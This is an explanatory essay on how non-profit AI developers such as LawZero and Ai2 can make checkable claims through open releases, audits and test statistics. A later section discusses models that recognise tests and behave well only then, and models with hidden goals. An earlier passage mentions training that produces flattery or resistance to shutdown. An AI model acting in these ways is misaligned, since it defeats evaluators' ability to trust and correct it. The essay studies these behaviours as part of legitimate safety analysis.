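# Open Science and Verification as Safeguards for a Non-Profit AI Developer: What Transparency Can and Cannot Guarantee

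## What a non-profit AI developer has to prove, and to whom

A non-profit AI developer builds artificial intelligence systems and has no owners who could take a share of its profits. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, for example, publishes its language models together with the data and code behind them. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who set out to build open versions of models that companies kept closed, and it became a non-profit institute in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. *Introducing LawZero* describes the system as "non-agentic", meaning that it explains and predicts but has no aims of its own to act on.

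Everyone who deals with a non-profit AI developer has to take something on trust. Donors give money years before there is anything to inspect. Regulators have to decide whether a system is fit for use, and hospitals and software firms have to decide whether to build on it, without having watched the developer train and test it. Non-profits tend to argue that they can be trusted because they have no shareholders to please and because they work in the open, where others can check what they do. People often overestimate what the absence of shareholders legally guarantees.

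### What the legal form settles

A non-profit may earn more than it spends, but it may not give the surplus to members, directors or founders. This ban, which lawyers call the non-distribution constraint, is the core of the legal form. It is meant to protect donors and buyers who cannot judge the quality of the work. A supplier who could keep the savings has a reason to skimp, and the ban weakens that reason. A non-profit must also state a purpose and keep to it, and in many countries it must disclose some of its finances. An American charity's annual return, Form 990, is public and lists its income, spending, directors and senior staff pay, though the public copy usually omits donors' names. Canada also publishes the returns of registered charities. A Canadian non-profit without that registration files less, and the tax agency keeps its return confidential, so a donor there should check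 whether the organization is a registered charity.

The officials who read these returns don't check test results. The ban doesn't keep commerce out either. A non-profit can sell products, pay high salaries and own a company that makes profits for investors. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, has owned such a company since 2019. LawZero also expects to have a product to sell. Patriquin (2026) reports in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that roughly 40 staff were working there on Scientist AI and products based on it, though managers could not yet say what the product would be. Sam Ramadori, the executive director, told him that LawZero would celebrate if everyone else's models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

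LawZero started with nearly $30 million from philanthropic donors, according to Booth (2025), *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy*. Bengio expected that to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), which would have carried the organisation to the end of 2026. In April 2026 he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that philanthropists had given about US$35 million and that he was negotiating with governments for far more. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (US$216 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. If both governments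 pay in full, they will have given about six times what philanthropists had given by April.

At its launch, LawZero (2025) said it had chosen the non-profit form to be "insulated from market and government pressures". But that form doesn't insulate a developer from a government that supplies most of its budget. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, welcomed the September funding as a way to get AI built "on Canadian terms", and the money comes with plans for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. None of this is evidence that either government has interfered with the research, but LawZero now has to demonstrate its independence from governments by means other than its tax status.

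Suppliers and partners also have influence over a non-profit developer. In July 2026, LawZero accepted a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, the chip maker that also supplies the companies whose systems LawZero hopes to restrain (LawZero, 2026). Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, incubated LawZero, serves as its operating partner and houses its office. Some pressures don't involve money. A laboratory that has staked its reputation on one idea has a motive to emphasize the experiments that support it, and even honest researchers make coding errors.

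### How a language model is made and tested

A language model's developer could publish its training data, its training code and its weights. The training data is a large body of text, and the weights are the long list of numbers that make up the model. Bengio calls a model with fewer than 10 billion weights "really small". The weights start out random. During training, the code feeds the model a passage, and the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is" and the model gives the actual next word, "Paris", a probability of 0.1. The code computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which here is about 2.3. The penalty would be about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at a probability of 1. The code then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.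 After enough passages, the weights hold much of what the text contained.

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. With a series of checkpoints, outsiders can find out when a behaviour first appeared, which they couldn't learn from the finished model alone.

A second stage of training turns the predictor into something people can use. The model produces many answers, people or programs mark them, and the code adjusts the weights towards the answers with good marks. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that a system which first imitates people and then works for their approval can pick up goals that nobody asked for, with results ranging from flattery to resisting shutdown. LawZero plans instead to rework the data so that the model learns to tell "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and never to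 reward the model for the effects of its answers on the world.

Testing mostly means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. On one benchmark of real software-engineering problems that Booth cites, the best score rose from 2% at the start of 2024 to 71.7% that December. Such scores are easy to misread. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that in LawZero's own experiments, most open-weight models, those whose weights anyone can download, lost benchmark points as soon as the team trained them a little further on anything. He thinks their makers had probably fitted them too closely to the tests. If he is right, the developers reported accurate scores that misled readers about what the models could do.

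### What LawZero publishes, and who oversees it

So far LawZero has mostly published papers, and its research page presents work on Scientist AI and on the inner workings of other developers' models. In April 2026 Bengio conceded that he had not yet "put out the math" behind his central claim. He published it at the start of July, in a paper with formal proofs and a list of experiments that could test its assumptions. Its main argument is that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training does nothing to encourage this, and it penalises the badly calibrated probabilities that such dishonesty would require.

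LawZero acknowledges that its argument addresses only one danger, that the predictor develops hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse by people, one-off honest mistakes and the larger acting systems that someone might build on top. A mathematician can check the proof without LawZero's help, but that doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a real system, and the proof may not cover the first real system. In April, Bengio said his short-term plans were to release the software that reworks the training data and a guardrail, a model that judges whether another AI's action is likely to cause harm. The guardrail would either be small or come from fine-tuning, which means training an existing open-weight model further. Fine-tuning costs much less than starting from nothing, but Bengio says it forfeits the mathematical guarantee, though he expects the result to be "probably" fine. Donors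 should treat that as an expert's reasonable guess.

Neither plan settles whether outsiders will ever get the weights of a full Scientist AI. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Bengio said that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and spread power more widely. He also warned that once open-weight models have dangerous abilities, nobody can stop bad actors from using them, since anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safety measures. A developer with that view may have good reason to withhold its best model. LawZero describes Scientist AI's predictions as "transparent, auditable and verifiable", but this description concerns the form of the system's answers and does not commit LawZero to letting anyone in particular inspect the system.

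LawZero (2026) named a six-member board in January. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it. The other members are Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive Sir John Rose, Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, and Bengio. Four of the six come from outside both LawZero and its operating partner. A Global Advisory Council started with Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, and LawZero later announced Jacinda Ardern as its second member (*Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand*). The board and council are meant to oversee strategy and keep the organisation to its mission, and their priorities for 2026 included fundraising and computing strategy. The people who protect the mission therefore also help raise money, which is normal for a charity but could put them in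 a difficult position if a large donor makes demands.

Bengio told Booth in 2025 that he wanted to "bring governments into the governance of LawZero" to protect it from the profit motive. That aim is in tension with the promise of insulation from governments, and none of the six directors represents a government. LawZero's team page also lists the chief executives of METR and Transluce, two non-profits that test AI systems, and the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. If any of those bodies assessed LawZero's work, readers would need to know about the tie.

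### Transparency, verification, evaluation and audit

People use these four words loosely, often as if publishing something were the same as having it checked. To see how they differ, suppose a non-profit reports that its guardrail blocks 95% of harmful requests, based on a test of 1,000 such requests.

Transparency means making information about a system or organisation available to outsiders. The non-profit posts the 1,000 requests, the guardrail's response to each one, the weights and the code that did the counting. Outsiders still don't know whether the figure is right, because the files may contain a mistake and may go unread for years.

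Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true without relying on the word of whoever made it. Suppose a developer reports that its guardrail blocked 950 requests. An outside team downloads the weights, runs the same requests and counts 948 blocks. The team accepts the claim because the guardrail's answers vary slightly from run to run.

Evaluation means measuring what a system can do or tends to do, whether or not anyone has made a claim about it. For example, the same team translates the requests into French, and the guardrail now blocks 600. The team also sends 1,000 harmless requests, and the guardrail blocks 300 of them. The original claim is still true, but it was a poor guide to the guardrail's quality, because a program that refused every request would have scored 100%.

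An audit is a systematic examination of claims, systems and practices by a third party that the developer does not control, and it usually involves non-public information. The auditors read internal records and interview staff. They learn that the developer tried twelve sets of requests and reported only the one with the best score, and that the version now in use lets more through than the tested version. The outside team could not have found either fact in the posted files.

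In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an audit must include both verification and evaluation, and that it requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". They doubt that transparency alone can lead people to place the right amount of trust in frontier systems, the most capable ones. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, other details mean little without an expert to interpret them, and the record of other industries gives outsiders reason to distrust companies that assess themselves. Bengio is one of the paper's 48 authors, though authors did not have to endorse every claim in it.

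Ai2 puts more weight on openness. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) argues that trust comes from letting independent researchers examine the evidence, which requires access to the data, code, checkpoints and evaluations as well as the model. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ai2 is writing about models, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations, including their security and how they make decisions. Even with every file from a training run, a researcher would not know who objected to the release or why the objection failed.

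### Three things to show

A developer first has to show that its reported results are true. This is the easiest of the three to prove, because others can repeat the work if they have the materials. One suitable experiment, described by Bengio, is to train a small model from scratch by the Scientist AI method and compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary open-weight model of the same size trained on the same data. Other researchers are best placed to judge such a result, and donors and officials mostly depend on their judgment.

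The developer also has to show that the system is safe enough to release. LawZero's guardrail would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block the action if that probability is above some threshold. Tests can measure how often the guardrail errs at a given threshold, but the difficulty is deciding how much error is acceptable, which tests cannot settle. Bengio himself calls the threshold a normative choice that belongs to society. On that question, the developer answers to regulators, users, and people who never chose to use the system but could be harmed by its failures.

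Last, the developer has to show that it will keep its promises to publish, stay independent and put safety before income. No experiment can show how an organisation will behave in five years, when the founder may have left and the grant may have run out. Donors and governments can look at what would make a promise hard to break, such as the terms of a funding contract or the board's power to overrule management, and at the developer's record. LawZero's record is short. Its proofs came out within three months of Bengio admitting that they were missing. The data software and the guardrail are the next items on the list he gave in April 2026.

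## Stating claims so that an outsider can check them

A developer that wants outsiders to believe in its results, its safety or its promises must first make claims that could turn out to be false. Outsiders can't check "We build AI responsibly", because nobody has agreed what would count against it. The developer could instead claim that its guardrail blocks at least 940 of a specified set of 1,000 requests, which anyone with the guardrail and the requests could test in an afternoon.

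### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

By 2020 many AI developers had adopted ethical principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) objected that these principles were not binding and that outsiders could seldom tell whether a developer followed them. The group included Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Google, universities and policy institutes. They compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than its publicity. AI had few comparable safeguards. They therefore asked developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". This is a looser standard than mathematical proof, since the evidence only has to make the claim more or less likely.

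The report recommended ten mechanisms for producing such evidence. Four are institutional and shape people's incentives: third-party audits, red-team exercises (attacking a system to find its faults), bounties for finding biases or safety flaws, and shared incident reports. Three concern software: audit trails that record how a system was built and used, interpretability research that aims to explain what happens inside a model, and privacy-preserving methods that limit how far a system exposes people's data. Three concern hardware: secure chips, precise accounting of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics. Academics need this computing power because if only a developer's richest rivals can afford to check a claim, most of the people who rely on it have to take it on trust.

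OpenAI, which employed two of the five lead authors, said at the time that it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms. Brundage and colleagues cautioned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that a developer could make checkable claims and still hold bad values or ignore the people its systems affect.

### Five kinds of claim

The mechanisms supply evidence. The evidence a developer needs depends on its claim, so it helps to sort claims by what would settle them.

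**Claims about an object**, such as "these are the weights of version 1.2", are the easiest to check. The developer publishes a hash, a short string that a standard program computes from a file and that changes completely if even one digit of the file changes. Anyone who downloads the weights can recompute the hash in minutes on an ordinary computer. A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not that the developer's website runs the same model, so a careful outsider also sends the same questions to the downloaded model and the website and compares the answers.

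An outsider can check **claims about a result**, such as "it scores 70% on this benchmark", by running the test again. For a small model and a thousand short questions, that might take an hour on a rented processor and cost a few dollars. Testing a large model on long software tasks could cost thousands. The developer has to specify the model version, the questions, the instructions given to the model and the scoring rule, or two honest teams will get different scores. The developer should also state whether the score describes only these questions or a wider field. A second run on the same 1,000 questions should score very close to 70%. If the questions are a random sample from a wider field, the margin of error for the whole field is about 3 points either way, so a rival model that scores 72% may be no better.

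**Claims about a process**, such as "we did not train on the test questions", concern past events that may have left little trace in the finished model. If the developer has published its training data, outsiders can search it for the questions, which may take days of computing. The search can show that the published data don't contain the questions, but not that the developer used no other data. Training the model again from the published data would be stronger evidence, but it costs about as much as the original training, and the second model is unlikely to match the first exactly. Auditors can instead read the internal logs, which takes weeks of expert time. Cryptographic records made during training may one day replace part of that work.

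**Claims of absence**, such as "it cannot help anyone make a nerve agent", can be refuted by one successful attempt but not proved by any number of failed ones, because the next attempt might work. Testing therefore has no natural end point. A developer that reports such a claim without saying who tried, for how long and with what tools gives readers almost nothing to judge it by.

**Claims about future conduct**, such as "we will not release the model if it fails this test", cannot be verified on the day the developer makes them. A lawyer can check in a few hours whether the promise names a trigger that outsiders could observe, a person who decides, and a penalty for breaking it. Someone must then monitor the developer for years, because developers do drop promises that become expensive to keep.

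### Two answers that outsiders confirmed

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No one could read that much code, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof as correct without anyone needing to read it all.

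The certificate uses four criteria from Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The post appeared eight days before the proof, so nobody could have tailored the criteria to it. The criteria require a reader to check whether the Lean code states the right theorem, whether it compiles, whether it proves that same statement, and whether the proof is valid.

It is easy to underrate how much the statement itself needs checking. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that for whole numbers a, b and c, and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But in Lean the whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A computer would still accept the statement as well-formed. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked a short statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Two separate tools then confirmed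 that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

Dozens of people compiled the code. Several programs then checked an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. The core of Lean's checker is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

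Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the time and hardware the checks took. One checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads and needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can rent a server that size for a few dollars an hour. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, posted the exported proof with its hash so that others could confirm they were checking the same file. He also listed two older checkers that did not process the proof because they did not support one type of definition in it, and he noted that this was not a rejection. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but the verdicts came from the checkers, which anyone can run without Claude.

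An earlier check came closer to depending on the company. Anthropic had asked the mathematician behind Xena to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine ran out of memory. He refused to vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic let him use a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The 2020 report called for computing power for academics to address this problem.

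The other case concerns numbers that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied for a cryptographic standard. In 2000 the American standards body NIST published a set of elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects used in cryptography. According to the cryptographer Valsorda, certificates that use these curves secure much of the web. Each curve came from a "seed", a string of 160 bits. The NSA never explained how it had picked the seeds, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. In 2023 Valsorda offered a bounty for finding out how the seeds were chosen.

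In October 2026 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that someone at the NSA had generated the NIST elliptic curve seeds by starting an ordinary random number generator with the current time in seconds, taking its output 20 bytes at a time, and trying each piece until one gave a valid curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to do the same and got the published seeds. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, is candidate number 1,842 from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

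Coincidence can't explain such a match. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and every published seed that Valsorda lists turns up within the first 7,026 candidates of its run. Multiplying the two gives roughly 440 billion possible outputs, against about 10⁴⁸ possible strings of 160 bits. The chance that an unrelated seed would appear among those outputs is less than one in 10³⁶. Readers don't have to trust Anthropic to accept the answer, because NIST had published the target 26 years earlier and they can check whether the recipe reproduces it.

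### What those checks left open

Neither check measured how much of the work Claude did. That is a claim about a process, and the same correct answer could have been produced in many ways.

According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), Anthropic says an employee asked an internal research model how the seeds had been made, gave it no hints, and had the answer in under half an hour. Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees by name and doesn't mention Claude. The two accounts are compatible, since people had to check the answer, write it up and claim the prize. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because the model is internal. Publishing the employee's request and the model's full log would help, and letting outsiders give the same request to the same model would help more. The answer is also incomplete. About half of the valid seeds that the procedure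 generates never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda found no good explanation for which ones the NSA kept.

Alpöge was open about how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle* quotes him as saying that he guided the work to the right setting, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the guidance and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the guidance. A single unguided run that reached a proof would refute the claim that AI could not have done it alone. However, outsiders would not know which model to test, because the announcement did not say which version of Claude Alpöge had used, as IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude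 Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted.

Readers can also think a developer is claiming more than it is. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems came with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers. A developer that posts evidence beside a claim should say which part of the claim the evidence covers.

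### How much a clean test record is worth

The seed case did settle one claim of absence. Cryptographers had described a way the NSA might have planted a weakness if it had been free to choose among 2⁷⁰ seeds, or about 10²¹. Valsorda calculated that an agency free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have had only about 2³⁰ choices, or a billion, which rules the method out. The argument works because the possibilities are few enough to count. A language model has too many possible inputs for this approach. Twenty words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁸⁰ strings, and real requests are often longer, so testers can only take a sample.

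Suppose testers send a model 300 harmful requests and it refuses every one. Let p be the true share of such requests that it would answer. If the tests are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this comes to 4.9%, so a model that fails one time in a hundred would still pass the whole test about one time in twenty. Statisticians usually take 5% as the cut-off. They look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, and call this the 95% upper bound. For n tests the equation is

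(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 300 clean tests the bound is therefore about 1%, which allows for up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean tests. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 tests. Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm, so 1% might be acceptable for rude answers but not for correct nerve agent recipes.

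The tests also have to be independent. If the testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one thirty times, they may have something closer to ten tests than 300, and ten clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is rough for small numbers.)

The larger difficulty is that the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose the test leaves out kinds of request that make up 1% of real use, perhaps because they are in a language the testers don't speak. The model might fail on all of these requests, so the bound for real use is about 2%, twice the figure the developer would report. Attackers widen the gap further, because someone who finds a wording that gets past the refusals will use it again and share it. The failure rate after release therefore depends on how hard people look for such wordings, which a sample drawn before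 release cannot measure.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the laboratory test and run their pollution controls in full only then, a practice American regulators exposed in 2015. A language model can develop similar behaviour without anyone intending it. If training rewards caution on short, tidy requests with one obvious trap, the model may learn to be cautious with requests of that type and less cautious in the long, untidy exchanges of ordinary use. A model with hidden goals, the danger that LawZero's proofs address, would have a further reason to behave well during tests.

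Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always refuses when it does. Only 30 of the 300 tests then provide information about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1% to about 10%. The testers don't know which 30 those are, and usually they don't know the proportion either. Running more tests can't solve the problem, because if the model recognises every test, even three million clean results leave its failure rate in ordinary use unknown. Testers can send the same request twice, once in the style of a test and once within a realistic conversation, and compare the answers. A difference shows that the model's behaviour depends on the setting. If they find none, the realistic version may not have been realistic enough.

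A developer can restate a claim of absence as a claim about a test result. For example, "the model cannot do X" becomes "these people, with these tools and this much time, did not get the model to do X". This claim is weaker, but outsiders can check it and judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Rewriting "our model is open and safe"

Suppose a non-profit is about to release a small chatbot for questions about medicines, and its draft announcement says "our model is open and safe". Outsiders can't check that sentence, but they could check the five below.

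| Kind | Rewritten claim | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The posted files, which have the hash printed here, are the complete weights of version 1.2, the version that runs on our website. | The hash differs, or the download and the website answer the same questions in clearly different ways. |
| Result | Version 1.2 refuses at least 940 of our 1,000 posted requests for dangerous doses and answers at least 900 of our 1,000 posted harmless questions. | A second run with the posted scoring program falls below either number. |
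| Process | Our training data contained none of these 2,000 questions, and we ran the test once, on the final version. | A search of the data finds one of the questions, or internal logs show earlier runs. |
| Absence | In 3,000 conversations drawn at random from our public trial, a pharmacist found no answer that recommended a lethal dose. For use like the trial's, we put the rate below 1 in 1,000. | Another pharmacist finds such an answer in the sample, or a larger sample points to a higher rate. |
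| Future conduct | If anyone reports such an answer, we will publish the report within 14 days. We will not release version 2 until the outside pharmacist named in our funding contract has confirmed the repair. | The 14 days pass without publication, or version 2 appears without the confirmation. |

The claim of absence takes the most work to check. One pharmacist would need 150 hours to read the sample at three minutes a conversation. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the non-profit would need three million conversations and 150,000 hours of reading, or about 80 years of full-time work. A program could read them faster, but the claim would then also depend on how often the program misses a lethal dose.

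A hospital that reads the table can see that it doesn't cover children, languages that the trial's users didn't write in, or people who download the weights and train the refusals away. A developer that releases its weights can hardly promise anything about what those people do. It also can't take the files back, so the promise about future conduct is tied to version 2.

Each claim includes a version because this kind of evidence becomes outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper on auditing that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The chatbot's weights could keep the same hash for years while the non-profit rewrites the standing instructions that its website sends with every question. The claim about the weights would still be true, but someone would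 have to rerun the tests.

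## Releasing the model, its data and its code

The hospital could test the medicines chatbot's claims only because the non-profit had posted the files behind them. Developers differ greatly in how many files they post, but many call their models "open" regardless. An open-weight model may come with little besides its weights, while a fully open model also comes with its training data, its code and the checkpoints saved during training. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the announcement of a model family released in November 2025, calls this whole chain the "model flow".

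### What each part lets a stranger check

With the weights, an outsider can rerun any benchmark, try new questions and inspect the numbers inside the model as it runs. They can also count the parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. IFM, a university research institute in Abu Dhabi, calls one of its K2 Horizon models "7B", for 7 billion parameters. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 7B*, a guide to running the model, gives the stored total as 9 billion, including the embeddings, a table that turns word fragments into numbers. IFM isn't hiding the difference, since it describes the model as "7B-core", but a buyer who wants to fit the model on a phone needs the larger figure.

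Many home computers have enough memory to re-test a small model. LM Studio's download page, *Olmo 3*, lists copies of the model that run in 6 to 19 gigabytes. These copies are compressed and can score slightly differently from the original, so a careful tester would try the full weights before disputing a published score. Re-testing cannot establish what data the model was trained on.

Outsiders need the training data to search for test questions, or for anything else that might explain a model's answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), a study of outdated medical knowledge in language models, searched the training data of Ai2's OLMo models for Cochrane reviews, which sum up the evidence on medical treatments. It found the reviews there, and suggests that models may hold on to old findings more firmly when the training data mention them often. Open data also help researchers study models whose data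 are secret. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses OLMo 2 to test methods meant to detect whether a model was trained on a given text, because the results can be checked against OLMo 2's known training data.

A developer that fine-tunes someone else's model can publish only its own share of the data. If LawZero builds its guardrail on an ordinary open-weight model, outsiders may be able to search the fine-tuning examples but not the trillions of words used to train the original model. Starting from a fully open model, whose training data is also public, would avoid this.

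Training code shows how the developer selected the text and which settings it used to train the model. For Olmo 3, Ai2 released a pool of 9 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), the mix of about 5.9 trillion it drew from the pool, and the programs it used. An outsider can run those programs on the pool and check whether they produce the same mix. A match wouldn't prove that Ai2 made the released weights with this version of the code.

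Checkpoints show when an ability appeared, and whether it came gradually or all at once. Researchers can also experiment with them. Ai2 describes a study in which Hoyeon Chang and colleagues resumed training from Olmo's checkpoints, added new facts to the training text, and watched the model learn and later forget them. To resume a run exactly where it stopped, researchers also need the optimiser state, a running record of past adjustments that the training program uses to decide the size of the next one. Checkpoints don't record what happened between them, and some get lost. Ai2 noted on the page for its first 7B model that it had lost a few because of an error.

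Logs record the penalty at each step of training, along with the training speed and any crashes. Someone who repeats the training can compare their penalty curve with the logged one and notice within days if the two diverge, long before final scores are available. But a log is only a file that the developer wrote, and it may be released late. The page for Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* listed the logs as "coming soon".

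Evaluation code specifies the wording of each question and the rule for marking the answer. Small discrepancies occur even when a developer is careful. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that the largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 points on Ai2's benchmarks and a rival, SmolLM3 3B, averages 56.7. *Olmicro*, a Korean summary of the technical report (Park, 2026), gives 56.6 and 56.9. The difference is harmless, and readers could recompute the averages because Ai2 also published the evaluation outputs. They can't tell from the code how many other tests the developer tried and left out.

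A licence determines whether a stranger may keep a copy, change it and publish a corrected version, but it doesn't make any claim easier to test. Apache 2.0, the licence for Olmicro and K2 Horizon, allows all of this. Datasets usually need their own licence. Ai2 (2024) reported in its May newsletter that it had moved Dolma, its training corpus, to the ODC-BY licence, which lets people copy and redistribute the collection if they give credit. That licence doesn't settle who owns the copyright in each text in the collection.

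The list of things to release is getting longer for AI agents, which act as well as answer. A research agent learns by searching for documents and earning rewards for good reports. If it searched the live web, nobody can repeat its training, because the web has changed since. Ai2 therefore released its DR Tulu 2 agent, on 1 December 2026, with the simulated search environments it had used for training. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, search fees came to $17.52 in simulation, against $4,548 on the live web, so outsiders can also afford to repeat this part of the training.

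### From Pythia to Olmicro

EleutherAI set the pattern for such releases in 2023 with Pythia, a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), EleutherAI trained every model on the same data in the same order and released intermediate checkpoints for each. Researchers who compare two Pythia models at the same step therefore know that both were trained on the same text. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports that training covered about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps.

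Researchers still use Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studies one of its models at 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 10,000 steps, presumably because a model changes fastest at the start. But Pythia has become a poor guide to current models. Its largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time.

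Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025 in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size starts as a base model that predicts text. Further training turns it into a "Think" model that reasons at length before it answers, or an "Instruct" model that answers directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists what Ai2 published for these models: the data for every stage, the code for training and for preparing the data, the intermediate checkpoints, the logs, the evaluation suite and a tool for removing test questions from training data. Ai2 also released smaller samples of the data, such as 150 billion tokens for the main stage, for people who can't work with trillions.

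Ettinger and colleagues also count Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus as fully open, and compare them with their own model. On the mathematics part of their tests, the 32B Olmo 3 base model scored 61.9, the 70B Apertus 39.7, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight Chinese model, 64.7. Ai2 chose these tests and ran them on its own model, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the Apertus team can download the evaluation code and check its own score.

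K2 Horizon shows why it is worth looking for the released files themselves. IFM launched the family on 3 September 2026 with six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. IFM's parent university, MBZUAI (2026), called it the largest fully open release in history and said every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. An IFM director invited developers to "verify every claim we make along the way". Reuters reported that the release included intermediate checkpoints.

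The download pages showed a more limited release at launch. On the page for *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM wrote that it had released the final checkpoint of its largest model and that the intermediate checkpoints, the data and the training code "will be released", but gave no date. It made the same promise for the second-largest model in *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*. For the 32B model, IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8* offered only a version from the first stage of final training. The 7B model did come with intermediate checkpoints, according to IFM's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

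On the day of the announcement, the 375B model was open-weight, and IFM had only promised to make it fully open. IFM's record gave that promise some support, because Ettinger and colleagues count K2-V2, its 70B model from December 2025, as fully open. But a regulator who relied on the press release would have believed that outsiders could already search the largest model's training data.

Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 as a successor to Pythia. It consists of five base models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which share one design and training recipe. The release includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Park explains that Ai2 trained each model on 2,000 tokens per non-embedding parameter in the main stage, whereas every Pythia model was trained on the same number of tokens. Each later stage starts with a fresh optimiser, so a researcher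 can take any checkpoint from the main stage and try a different continuation.

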